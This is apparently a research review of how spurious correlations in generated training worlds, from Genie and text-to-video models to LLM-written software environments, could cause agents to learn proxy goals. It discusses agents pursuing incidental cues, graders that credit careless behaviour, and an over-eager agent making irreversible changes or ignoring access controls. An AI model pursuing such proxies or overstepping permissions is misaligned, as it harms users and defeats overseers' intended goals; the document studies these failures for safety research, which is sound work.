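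The argument is weaker on the step from understanding an instruction to acting on it. Ordinary Gemini models can describe a campfire, but without gameplay training Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the team's game tasks, and the more capable Gemini Pro 7.0%. Much of this failure was probably clumsiness with the controls. Still, the models have to learn the connection between words and movement largely from training, which can introduce spurious correlations. The team points out a flaw of this sort in some of its own data. Players described their actions only after recording their sessions, so the descriptions do not necessarily match what they had been trying to do. To connect instructions and actions more closely, the team also recorded pairs of people, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out.

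Training on actions can also damage what a model already knows. The team cites 2025 research on robot models in which training only on action data could "erode conversational ability entirely". To prevent this, the team mixed ordinary Gemini training data into the gameplay data, which largely worked. The finished agent's score was 15.4% lower than the original Gemini model's on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test, in relative terms. The team considers these drops minor. The tests don't measure whether the agent still connects the word "mushroom" with mushrooms, but its performance in unfamiliar games suggests that it does.

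The multiple-choice experiments by Mishra and colleagues come closer to testing the argument, though only with text. Some of their models calculated the right number and still picked A, so being able to solve the task did not ensure a correct answer. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, which suggests that prior knowledge favors the intended goal at the start of training. Training can still erode that advantage if the reward never distinguishes the goal from the proxy.

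SIMA 2's gains in natural worlds are consistent with the argument but don't confirm it. An agent that reaches a red mushroom after practising on lollipops may be following the instruction, or it may be walking to the brightest object it can see. An experimenter could test this by putting a red mushroom, a brown mushroom and a red flower in one forest and changing only the instruction. An agent that goes to the red mushroom when told to go to the brown one is responding to something other than the words. Genie 3 should be able to produce such forests, because text prompts can alter a world while it runs. NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* presents this ability as a way to model counterfactuals. The SIMA team reports no test of this kind in Genie 3.

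### Genie 4

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on October 27, 2026. It has sound, more advanced physics and steering by Gemini models. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, says future applications include worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills, but it reports no new training results. The page also describes an early robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while Genie 4 renders the scene.

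That arrangement gives up the separation that Google had emphasised with Genie 3. A world model given the caption "the gripper picks up the cup" might show a successful grasp whether or not the gripper's movements would have achieved one. A robot that learned from such scenes could get credit for a careless grasp. DeepMind doesn't report training a robot this way, and the captions may only steer a demonstration, but anyone who uses the setup for training will need to prevent the plan in the captions from affecting the simulated physics.

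The generator is also more closely related to the likely judge than before. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Genie 4 builds on Gemini Omni, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks complicated prompts into steps and monitors the scene to keep those steps on track. If a Gemini model then scored the agent's attempts, as one did for SIMA 2, related models would shape the world and judge the agent's behavior in it. Shared associations seem more likely in that case, though the judge doesn't have to be a Gemini model.

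Sessions remain short. Google DeepMind gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction, while Gangwar reports scenes that stay consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit for Genie 3. This seems to conflict with the "few minutes" that Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave for Genie 3, though the figures may measure different things. By any of these figures, an agent trained in Genie worlds practises only what fits into a few minutes. Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent shows why this could matter, because its training runs were too short to include the stage when shields stopped being useful.

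Within a session, visual details can drift and objects can change or disappear, especially after several complex edits or when the user moves around. An agent trained under those conditions could learn to prefer objects in view to ones it saw earlier, because the earlier ones may no longer exist. That reason doesn't apply in a real kitchen, where a cup behind a door is still there when the agent can't see it.

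Another stated limitation could directly create a spurious correlation. Genie 4 often produces clear, readable text only when the prompt includes that text. If a designer asks for a building with a door marked "Exit", that word may be the only legible sign in the building. An agent could learn to walk to any readable text, which would work in thousands of such buildings but fail in a real one with room names and fire notices. A designer who knows about this limitation can add other signs to the prompt. But DeepMind now offers Genie 4 through its developer tools as well as to some subscribers, so some people who build training worlds with it may not have read the list of limitations.

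### Whether anyone has demonstrated the whole chain

A complete demonstration of this kind of goal misgeneralization would require a learned generator whose worlds contain an unplanned correlation between the goal and an incidental feature. An agent trained in those worlds with a correct reward would then have to pursue the feature, and keep pursuing it competently in worlds where the correlation no longer held.

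SIMA 2 does not demonstrate that hidden correlations in generated worlds cause goal misgeneralization. The team trained an agent in a learned generator's worlds, but they did not measure the correlations in those worlds or test the agent for a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues showed that agents can learn a proxy goal from correlations in training, but they used worlds generated by hand-written code. Mishra and colleagues used an agent with prior knowledge of its task, but they created the correlation themselves by putting the correct answer in position A. A full demonstration may exist elsewhere in the literature. Combining these experiments does not provide one, because we would still have to assume that correlations in a learned generator's worlds are strong enough to mislead an agent that starts with Gemini's knowledge and receives its goal in words.

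That assumption looks testable with existing tools. A team could generate several hundred worlds for one kind of task and have people record where the target is and what surrounds it. One copy of the agent would train in those worlds, and a second copy would train in versions with the target moved. People, instead of a Gemini model, would then judge both copies in new worlds where the target is far from the object that usually appears near it. If the first copy went to that object much more often than the second, the result would link the correlation in the generated worlds to a misgeneralized goal. If both went to the target, the result would support the argument from language, which SIMA 2's published scores cannot test.

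## Text-to-video models: things that appear together without being asked for

Text-to-video models turn a written description into a short clip. They are easier to test than an interactive generator like Genie 3, and several groups have measured which things these models tend to show together.

Most text-to-video models are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to a captioned clip, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy clip and the caption. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. If keys in the training clips usually lie near doors, associating keys with doors reduces the network's errors, so training strengthens the association. When a prompt mentions only a key, the model will usually fill the rest of the frame with what surrounded keys in its training clips.

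### Keys and doors

Suppose a model trains on 10,000 clips of building interiors. Doors appear in 4,000 of them, keys in 200, and both in 180. The conditional probability of a door given a key is the share of key clips that also show a door:

p(door | key) = p(key, door) / p(key) = 0.018 / 0.02 = 0.9

In the other direction it is 0.018 / 0.4, or 0.045. A prompt for a key will usually produce a door as well, but the reverse is rare.

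Conditional probability can mislead when one of the things is common everywhere. If people appear in 9,000 of the clips, including 180 of those with keys, then p(person | key) is also 0.9, although people are no more common around keys than anywhere else. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two things appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

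PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

For keys and doors this is log [0.018 / (0.02 × 0.4)] = log 2.25, or about 0.81 with natural logarithms. For keys and people it is log 1, or zero. A negative value means two things appear together less often than they would by chance.

A generator that copied these proportions would put a door in 90% of its key worlds. If the key always lay beside the door in those worlds, an agent that had learned to seek doors would fail only in the other 10%, so α would be 0.1. That is 20 times the figure in the blue lamp example, and five times the 2% of CoinRun levels that made agents much less likely to run past the coin. A faithful copy of the footage might therefore do little harm, at least in a game like CoinRun, but the danger grows if the generator puts doors in more than 90% of key worlds.

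### Turning up the guidance

Diffusion models usually have a setting called the guidance scale, which users raise to make the output follow the prompt more closely. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, write the distribution that guidance aims for as

p_w(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x)^w

where x is a picture, y is the prompt and w is the scale. At w = 1 this is the ordinary distribution of pictures that match the prompt. At w = 2, a picture that fits the prompt twice as well gets four times the weight instead of twice.

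The keys and doors example can roughly illustrate the effect of the exponent w. Suppose a crude model scores how well a scene fits the word "key" only by whether the scene has a door. Keys appear in 4.5% of the clips with doors and 0.33% of those without, a ratio of 13.5, so the odds of a door in the output are (0.4 / 0.6) × 13.5^w. At w = 1 the odds are 9 to 1, which matches the 90% in the data. At w = 2 they rise to about 122 to 1 and α falls from 0.1 to 0.008. At w = 3, α is 0.0006.

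Real models also respond to the key itself, and a clearly visible key fits the prompt with or without a door, so the true effect should be much smaller. Some of it may remain, because the picture is mostly noise early in generation, and a large shape like a door may emerge before a small one like a key. Kim and colleagues prove that the target proportions stay fixed at every guidance scale if the guidance scores have the same distribution in both groups of pictures, which here would be scenes with and without doors. In their tests on gender, the image model FLUX.2 became more biased as the scale rose. Their correction for this bias works only for an attribute that someone has named.

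Other sampling settings matter too. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained models fixed and changed only how they drew samples. Different settings made a spurious correlation stronger or weaker. They had expected extra randomness during sampling to help, because it lets the process move towards rarer pictures. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) reports that a diffusion model trained on strongly correlated data amplifies the correlation. The method relies on this amplification, using the model's pictures to train a deliberately biased helper for correcting other models.

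So two teams could use the same generator with the same prompts and get training worlds with different values of α. Someone who checks a generator at one guidance scale would have to check it again after changing the scale.

### A basketball without a hoop

Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMDT*, tested seven text-to-video models on common and rare pairs. They used language models to extract objects, attributes and actions from the captions of real videos, then counted how often these appeared together across 11,473 videos. The common pairs were the most frequent ones, such as a basketball and a basketball hoop. For the rare pairs, they chose things that never appeared in the same video, because even pairs with a low count still seemed to belong together.

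Prompts for rare pairs asked for both things, while prompts for common pairs asked for one "without generating" the other. Each of the five tasks (objects, attributes, actions, counting and positions) had 25 prompts of each kind. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, checked frames from each clip. The table gives scores out of 100, alongside scores on difficult prompts unrelated to rare or common pairs.

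| Model | Availability | Pair prompts, all tasks | Pair prompts, objects only | Other difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luma | closed | 82.9 | 89.8 | 63.8 |
| Pika | closed | 77.3 | 82.6 | 56.5 |
| VideoCrafter2 | open | 38.4 | 58.4 | 50.4 |
| OpenSora 1.2 | open | 36.4 | 46.8 | 51.8 |
| Vchitect-2.0 | open | 35.3 | 50.4 | 58.5 |
| CogVideoX-5B | open | 33.1 | 43.0 | 44.8 |
| Nova Reel | closed | 26.5 | 48.9 | 62.2 |

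In the column for objects, a clip gets half marks if it shows the basketball with the unwanted hoop, or if it shows only one object from a rare pair. A model that always added the usual companion and never managed an unusual combination would therefore score 50. Five of the seven models scored between 43 and 58. They could have reached those scores in other ways, such as by succeeding completely half the time and drawing nothing relevant the other half, and Potter and colleagues don't give separate scores for common and rare pairs.

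The researchers suggest that open models rely too much on common combinations, perhaps because their training data isn't varied enough. Nova Reel is closed and came last, so openness can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also kept the prompts on which two other open models did worst, one of which was a smaller CogVideoX, and this may have widened the gap between open models and the leaders.

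The test has a more basic drawback for training worlds. A prompt that says to leave out the hoop still contains the word "hoop", and a model that handles "without" badly may draw one just because the word is there. To measure what a model adds without being asked, one would prompt it for a basketball, leave hoops unmentioned, and count how many of the videos contain one.

### Asking for the unusual

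A designer who suspects that keys and doors appear together in generated videos might ask for keys in other places, but this works only if the generator follows the request. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied such requests using 80 everyday tasks. Each task came with its regular tool, two unusual tools that would work (such as a hardcover book for driving in a nail) and two that could not (such as a sponge for cutting a carrot). Some prompts left the outcome open, and others described it in full.

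Even when the prompt spelled out the outcome, the video models did much worse on unusual tools. Human raters gave OpenAI's Sora-2 an average of 70% for getting the interaction right with regular tools, 46% with unusual ones and 47% with impossible ones. Google's Veo-3.1 got 79%, 45% and 44%. According to Li, Hong and colleagues, the models often showed what people normally do with the object instead of the requested outcome.

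That explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from a general weakness at depicting tool use. Sora-2 failed about 30% of the checks even with a hammer and a nail, and the most frequent fault for impossible tools was an abrupt jump between frames. The researchers did not count how often each tool appeared in any model's training data. Instead, a language model proposed which tools were conventional, and people checked its proposals.

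The practical problem remains whatever the cause. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 prompts, 200 of which specify a key far from any door. If the generator adds a door beside the key in 150 of those, the designer believes that α is 0.2 when it is 0.05. Counting the prompts would not reveal the error, so a person or a program has to examine the generated worlds.

### What game recordings leave out

Playable learned world models often train on gameplay recordings, in which players use some actions much more than others. *GameFactory* (2025) found that the key for moving forward appeared over 100 times more often than the key for moving backward in a set of human Minecraft recordings. A model trained on those recordings moved forward when told to jump on the spot, because jumping and moving forward went together in the recordings. It also stood still when told to move backward.

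*GameFactory* avoided the problem by recording new footage in which every basic action was equally common. *Hunyuan-GameCraft* (2025) describes an easier fix for the same forward bias, which was to balance the directions of movement in the sample, play clips in reverse to get more backward motion, and finish training on computer-rendered footage with evenly spread directions.

However, an agent that picks its moves uniformly at random tends to stay near where it started. *AdaWorld* (2025) deliberately skewed its automatic players' choices so that they would get further into each game. The resulting data covers places more evenly but actions less evenly.

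Human players also visit some places more than others. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026) describes a year's worth of recordings from the team game Bleeding Edge, in which players appeared disproportionately at their starting points and in the narrow corridors leading from them. A random sample of the recordings missed some parts of the map entirely. The researchers could train their model on about one day of play by choosing footage for its coverage of the map.

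The choice of games also skews the training data. Retro games made up 49% of *AdaWorld*'s training mixture, and another 2% came from Procgen, which includes CoinRun. If the developers used CoinRun in its usual form, its coins appeared only at the far right. He, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *GameVerse* that the first Genie model was trained on 30,000 hours of platform games, a genre in which the prize usually lies at the end of the level. Their own collection draws on YouTube recordings of at least 110 games. They selected open-world titles, which should weaken the link between the prize and the end of the level, but people choose what to upload and probably leave out recordings in which the player explores and finds nothing.

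None of these papers measures where goals appear in the player's view. *GameVerse* might make this possible. A vision-language model captioned its 69,700 clips, describing landmarks and visible objects separately from the player's actions, so someone could count what players walk towards and what stands beside it. Until then, the link between forward motion and goals is only a reasonable guess. People mostly walk towards what they want, so it will tend to be straight ahead in their recordings.

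### Judges that rely on context

A vision-language model judged the clips in *VMDT*, and Gemini judged SIMA 2's attempts in Genie 3. If these models also rely on familiar surroundings to recognize objects, they may miss a key on a lawn or report one by a door when none is there.

*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this reliance across several kinds of recognition model. It computed PMI for pairs drawn from 80 types of object in about 117,000 photographs, then divided it by −log p(x, y) to keep the result between −1 and 1. A toaster scores high with a microwave and low with a car. Performance dropped by 5.4 to 11.0 points, depending on the model, when an object appeared in an unlikely combination.

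Photographs of unusual pairings, such as a toaster beside a giraffe, are scarce, so the researchers also generated scenes with an image model. People asked to list what they saw found the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it was alone, and in 97.3% of scenes where its companions had never appeared with it in the photographs. A recognition model with standard training fell from 98.0% to 67.0% across the same two conditions. In pilot runs, the image model added clutter that no prompt had mentioned. The researchers kept 44.6% of the rendered scenes after rejecting faulty ones and balancing the groups.

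*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) traces the effect to training data. Qu and Xie computed PMI for pairs of words in the 400 million captions used to train CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They then generated 200,000 images of such pairs. CLIP recognised the main object 14 percentage points more often in the 5% of images with the highest PMI than in the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97.

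LLaVA, a chatbot built on CLIP, inherited the weakness. On open-ended questions about images, its accuracy differed by 15 points between the same extremes. It was also more likely to answer "yes" when the things in a question often appear together. Qu and Xie conclude that it tends to do this whatever the image shows, but they tested this only on questions whose correct answer was yes, so their result is weak evidence that LLaVA reports things that are absent.

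The distinction matters for the blue lamp calculation, in which a judge reduced the exit-seeker's advantage from α to α(1 − q − r). Overlooking objects in odd places raises r, the chance of failing an agent that reached the real goal. If r were 0.31, as large as the drop in the *Stranger Things* test, and q were zero, the exit-seeker would keep 69% of its advantage. To reverse the advantage, the judge would also have to pass many agents that went to the wrong thing, and these studies provide little evidence on that. LLaVA-OneVision, the model in *Stranger Things* most like a Gemini judge, also had smaller gaps than the others on the generated scenes.

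Training on odd combinations of objects helps, but mainly on images like those used in training. After Qu and Xie trained CLIP on photographs with unrelated objects pasted in, its accuracy gap on such pictures fell from 10 points to 1, but the effect of PMI hardly changed on their generated images. Gairola and colleagues also pasted objects into images, favouring objects that rarely appear together. For one model, this removed a 22.2-point gap on their generated scenes but only reduced the gap on real photographs from 5.5 points to 3.9.

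### Larger models and fuller prompts

Some evidence suggests these biases will fade. Luma and Pika already handled most of the pair prompts in 2025. In *Stranger Things*, replacing the network inside one object detector with a larger one cut the gap from 9.5 points to 5.4. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real clips were less predictable to 13 open video models when played backwards, especially clips that showed one event causing another. Larger models generally ranked higher (rank correlation 0.66), as did newer ones (0.46). That test concerns cause and effect, so it is only indirect evidence about keys and doors.

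Larger models have helped less elsewhere. Among four versions of CLIP trained on the same captions, the gap between high and low PMI was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest. More training data did not help. In *Stranger Things*, the gap was 9.5 points for a model trained on 400 million images with text and 11.0 for a similar one trained on 2 billion. A larger web collection presumably contains more unusual pairs, but also more of the usual ones.

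Detailed prompts can remove some of the apparent bias. Roos and colleagues describe earlier research on gender in pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model. Much of the model's apparent exaggeration of stereotypes in its training data arose because researchers tested it with short prompts, although it had learned from detailed captions. Some exaggeration remained after they accounted for this mismatch.

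Video models seem to benefit less than image models from prompts that describe the outcome. In *TAILOR*, such descriptions raised human ratings of interactions with unusual tools by 3 to 5 points for all four image models. Among the video models, one gained 8 points, while the other three lost 2, 3 and 5. Fuller prompts can also add new correlations, as with the lollipop by the till.

### Counting pairs without a person

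Researchers could use PMI to check generated worlds automatically. A recognition model could list the objects in each world, and a program could compute PMI for every pair. Eighty types of object give only 3,160 pairs, so a computer can easily check them all, and nobody has to suspect in advance that keys and doors are correlated.

A recogniser's own bias would make the correlation look stronger than it is. This error is fairly safe, because it would cause more false alarms than missed problems. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 key worlds have no door, and the recogniser misses the key in 31 of those but in no others. The program would then find 69 worlds without a door among 969, and estimate α as 0.07 instead of 0.1.

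A larger gap is that the check misses correlations in where things are. In the blue lamp example, all 1,000 buildings contain both a lamp and an exit, so the PMI of "lamp" and "exit" is log 1, or zero. The same is true of the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. A program would find these correlations only if it also recorded positions, for instance by counting "lamp within a metre of the exit" as a separate feature. That multiplies the number of pairs, and the program would still miss features that have no name.

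## Agent World Model: training environments written by a language model

The 1,000 environments in Agent World Model are small software applications, such as a pet-sitting marketplace or a warehouse stock system. Each has a database and tools, which are functions the agent can call to read or change the data. The agent gets a request in words and has to carry it out with the tools. These environments contain no pictures, so there are no objects in view to list and count, but the database records also have incidental features, such as their dates, owners and order in the table.

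### From a website's name to a working application

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write nearly everything. It first expanded the names of 100 popular websites into 1,000 scenarios. A language model filtered out scenarios that depend on written content, such as news sites, because invented news stories, unlike invented bookings, are not usable data. Software dropped any scenario too similar to an earlier one, and a cap limited common types such as online shops.

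GPT-5 then wrote ten tasks for each scenario, each a single sentence with every detail needed to complete the task. It designed a database with only the tables those tasks required and filled it with sample records so that every task was possible. It then wrote about 35 tools per environment, in roughly 2,000 lines of code. Finally, it wrote code to check each task by comparing the database before and after the agent's attempt. GPT-5 had up to five tries at repairing anything that failed to run. The whole process cost about $57 per 100 environments.

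The tasks therefore come before the data, and the model generates records to make those tasks possible. A real shop's records accumulate for reasons unrelated to the next request. A recurring pattern in how the model generates records could tie the right record to the same incidental feature in every environment, if such a pattern exists.

### Training and outside tests

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on 526 of the environments. The agent attempted each task 16 times, and training reinforced its actions in the attempts that scored above the average. GPT-5 judged each attempt using the agent's actions and the checking code's results. A completed task received a reward of 1, and a partly completed one received 0.1. A badly formed tool call ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

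They then tested the agents on three outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly, τ²-bench simulates customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and MCP-Universe uses real online services. The table gives percentage scores for the 8-billion-parameter agent.

| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
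| Same tasks, replies simulated by GPT-5 | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler, 191 environments | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model, 526 environments | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Agent World Model also improved the smaller and larger agents' overall scores on all three benchmarks. EnvScaler, a similar system, builds its environments around existing sets of tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that these tasks overlap with τ²-bench, the only benchmark where EnvScaler did best. EnvScaler's agent lost 17 points on BFCLv3, so training in generated environments can make an agent considerably worse at other tasks.

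### What the diversity scores measure

Wang and colleagues used several measures to check whether their environments repeated one another. For one, they converted each environment's description, database design and tool list into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The average distance between embeddings stayed stable as the collection grew, whereas it would have shrunk if GPT-5 had started producing the same shop under new names.

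Another measure compared the structure of the code and found that 0.0% of functions were duplicated across environments. This would catch copied code even if the variables had been renamed. The paper also compared tool names, dividing the number of names two environments share by the number of distinct names across both. Two environments with 35 tools each and one name in common would score 1/69, or about 0.014. The average was 0.004, or roughly one shared name for every three or four pairs of environments.

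These scores are good and rule out a collection made of a few relabeled templates, but they provide no evidence about whether the same cue leads to the right answer in every environment.

### The newest record

Suppose an agent has to cancel a dog's walk on the pet-sitting site, correct a stock count in the warehouse and renew a loan in a film library. The three applications have different tables, code and tool names, but in each one the agent needs the most recently created record in the table. The same is true in 980 of the 1,000 environments. An agent that always picks the newest record will succeed in those 980, so α, the share of distinguishing worlds, is 0.02.

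Suppose someone shuffles the dates within each table. Agent World Model's databases average 129 records in 18.5 tables, or about seven per table, so the right record will be the newest about one time in seven. This raises α from 0.02 to about 0.86. The three diversity scores stay the same, because Wang and colleagues calculated them from descriptions, database designs, code and tool names, not from the sample records, which contain the cue.

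This example is hypothetical, and the task wording offers some protection against the agent learning the cue. If the request names the dog, matching the name is about as easy as sorting by date. The agent gains more from the cue when a request describes the record indirectly, as in "the order that arrived damaged", because it might otherwise have to open several orders, while taking the first row of a newest-first list needs a single call.

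Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 for records with varied dates, but the right record can still be at the top of the table when dates vary. To rule that out, someone would have to check where the right record falls in each table, which requires suspecting that dates matter. Searching for such patterns through a model's errors requires less foresight.

### Regularities that the instructions create

Some regularities in Agent World Model come from its instructions for writing the environments. The person the agent acts for always has user number 1 and is the first entry in the table of users. Most of the orders, posts and similar records also belong to that person. The agent's instructions give this number, so using it is correct. But training never penalises an agent for assuming that the first user is the one it works for, because α is zero for that assumption. In a company's real system, the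 first account might be an administrator's.

Deletion tasks have a similar problem. The instructions ask for "expendable records that can be safely deleted", which makes sense for a test database but also means that the deletions users request in training are safe. Wang and colleagues warn that an over-eager agent could make irreversible changes or access data without permission, because the environments assume the user has already logged in and don't train the agent to respect access controls.

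The training tasks also omit cases where the agent should refuse. The 8-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 on the part of BFCLv3 that tests resistance to hallucination. Wang and colleagues think the likely cause is the reward for correct format, which encourages tool calls and penalises refusals. If so, the drop is partly due to a fault in the reward. The smaller agent's score hardly changed and the larger one's rose slightly, so the drop is weak evidence of a general effect.

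When Wang and colleagues tried other models as the generator, the average distance between environments was similar: 0.34 for GPT-5, 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.35 for a Qwen model. They conclude that the diversity comes from the design of the pipeline. By the same reasoning, regularities that come from the pipeline's instructions would probably remain if the generator changed.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, found a different regularity in generated tasks and removed it. Their generator often wrote the whole procedure into the request, such as checking the logs, then the database, then undoing the last update, so following the request step by step was always best. The agent's attempts were nearly identical, which left little to compare in training. The researchers had a model rewrite each request as a vague complaint and give the missing details to a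 simulated user, so that the agent had to ask for them. They did this to strengthen the training signal, but it also produced 15,096 tasks in which following the request is not enough.

### How alike language models' outputs are

Where the instructions leave a choice open, the result depends on the generator's habits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how repetitive those habits are in ordinary writing. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, using settings that encourage varied output. They analysed more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical.

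When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a social media page. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

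*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a baseline, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Some of the effect remains, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

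They also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other comparisons appeared less often. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety.

Both studies covered only open-ended text, not tasks, databases or environments. A model's habits in choosing metaphors may not carry over to how it orders records in a table. Wang and colleagues' diversity scores do cover environments, but not the choices that would matter here.

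If such habits do carry over, the share of the most common choice matters more than the average similarity. If a generator arranged its records one way as often as these models chose the river, nearly 20% of environments would be exceptions. That is ten times the 2% that considerably changed agents' behaviour in CoinRun. Switching to a different generator might add little variety, since different models seem to share some of their most common choices.

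### Simulated replies and inverted rules

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, in which a language model simulates the environment instead of writing its code. When the agent calls a tool, OpenAI's o4-mini invents a plausible reply without running any software. At the end, o4-mini also decides whether the agent succeeded.

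On office tasks involving several applications, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained in the simulator did better than one trained in the real environment. It completed 64.7% of two-application tasks, compared with 60.8%, and 34.5% of three-application tasks, compared with 28.6%. Li, Inan and colleagues attribute this partly to better feedback. When a meeting could not be booked, the real software returned a fixed error message, whereas the simulator's message identified the clash with a lunch break.

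Software in deployment may not give helpful error messages. An agent trained with them could learn to try something and wait for an explanation, which fails when none comes. The test results suggest this did little harm here, but the paper acknowledges that simulation may introduce bias relative to real use. Simia also generates written examples for agents to imitate, in one case expanding about 5,000 recorded conversations into 90,000. Each new conversation follows the format and approximate length of an original, so a quirk in one original could appear in about 18 new conversations.

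Agent World Model's environments are written in code, which is easier to examine than a simulator. Someone who suspects the newest-record cue can sort the databases by date and count how often the cue holds. This is harder in Simia, where the records may not exist until the agent asks for them.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, also have a model write code, but they deliberately vary the rules. They separate each environment into its underlying rules, what the agent can observe, and a "skin" that turns observations into text or images, so one set of rules can have several appearances. They selected 36 environments from 100 themes, at an average cost of $4.12 per environment. Eight of these invert the meanings of words, so poison restores health and water reduces it.

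Those eight are distinguishing worlds for an agent that relies on the usual meanings of words, so α is 0.22. They would not address the newest-record cue, because designers can only invert a link they have thought of. Training on many such worlds might also teach an agent to distrust labels that are nearly always right in real software. Zhang, Peng and colleagues used the environments to compare ways of improving an agent's prompt or code, but don't report whether training on inverted rules makes agents rely less on cues.

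### A label that triggers a search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent on data with an incidental cue and measured how much the agent relied on the cue. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a web search tool and a Python interpreter, and trained it on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each training run, they added one cue to all the factual questions but none of the mathematics problems. They then tested the agent on mathematics problems with and without the cue.

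The cues were a label resembling a web-index reference, an instruction to put the final answer between tags, and the word "reference" in brackets. The table shows the search rate in per cent on two sets of mathematics problems, none of which needed a search.

| Cue used in training | DeepMath, cue present | DeepMath, no cue | GSM8K, cue present | GSM8K, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
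| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| "Reference" | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

Agents trained without cues almost never searched, even when the test problem contained a cue. Accuracy was a poor measure of how much a cue increased searching. On GSM8K, the web-index label raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The answer-tag instruction raised the search rate by less but lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

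In the reverse experiment, adding cues that suggest computer code to the mathematics problems in training did not make agents run much more Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that an agent attaches a cue to a tool only after it has learned to use that tool well. The agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed almost flat.

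With the code cues attached to the factual questions instead, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points, so a cue seems to work much better when its meaning fits the tool. The explanation based on competence relies on one comparison, between search and Python, with one training run per condition, and the two tools differ in other ways. If this explanation is right, better agents could be more vulnerable to such cues.

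Yang and colleagues also weakened the link between the answer-tag instruction and the factual questions. When 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual, the cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70% the effect disappeared. Exceptions in 20% of the cued examples were therefore too few, although exceptions in only 2% of levels were enough in CoinRun.

The likely reason is that L, the average loss in each exceptional case, is close to zero for needless searches. An agent that searches needlessly can ignore the result and still answer correctly, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets no reward. Even a large α therefore creates little pressure to stop relying on the cue.

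Their remedy raises L. A small language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call carried a penalty of 0.5. The cue's effect on searches fell to between 0 and 0.3 points, with no loss of accuracy compared with agents trained without cues. This is one of the few remedies so far that work without anyone identifying the cue. However, it requires a judge that can recognise the unwanted action from the question alone. A judge can do this for a needless search on a mathematics problem, but not for cancelling the wrong dog's walk, which looks like cancelling the right one.

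The agent in these experiments still tried to answer the question, so it had learned a bad habit in choosing tools rather than a different overall goal. The experiments show that language-model agents can pick up such cues during training, but not how often generated environments contain them, because the researchers planted the cues themselves.

### Whether more environments wash the cues out

Training on many environments plausibly solves the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained their smallest agent on 10 environments, its performance dropped severely, probably because it overfitted to them. Its performance improved substantially with 100 environments and further with 526. A quirk of one application is useful in only one of the 526 environments, so training is unlikely to reinforce it.

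Results on real websites also support this. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes web agents trained partly in synthetic copies of websites. Four copies imitate sites including Allrecipes and GitHub. Training in them improved performance on the live sites, and cues that exist only in the copies cannot explain that improvement.

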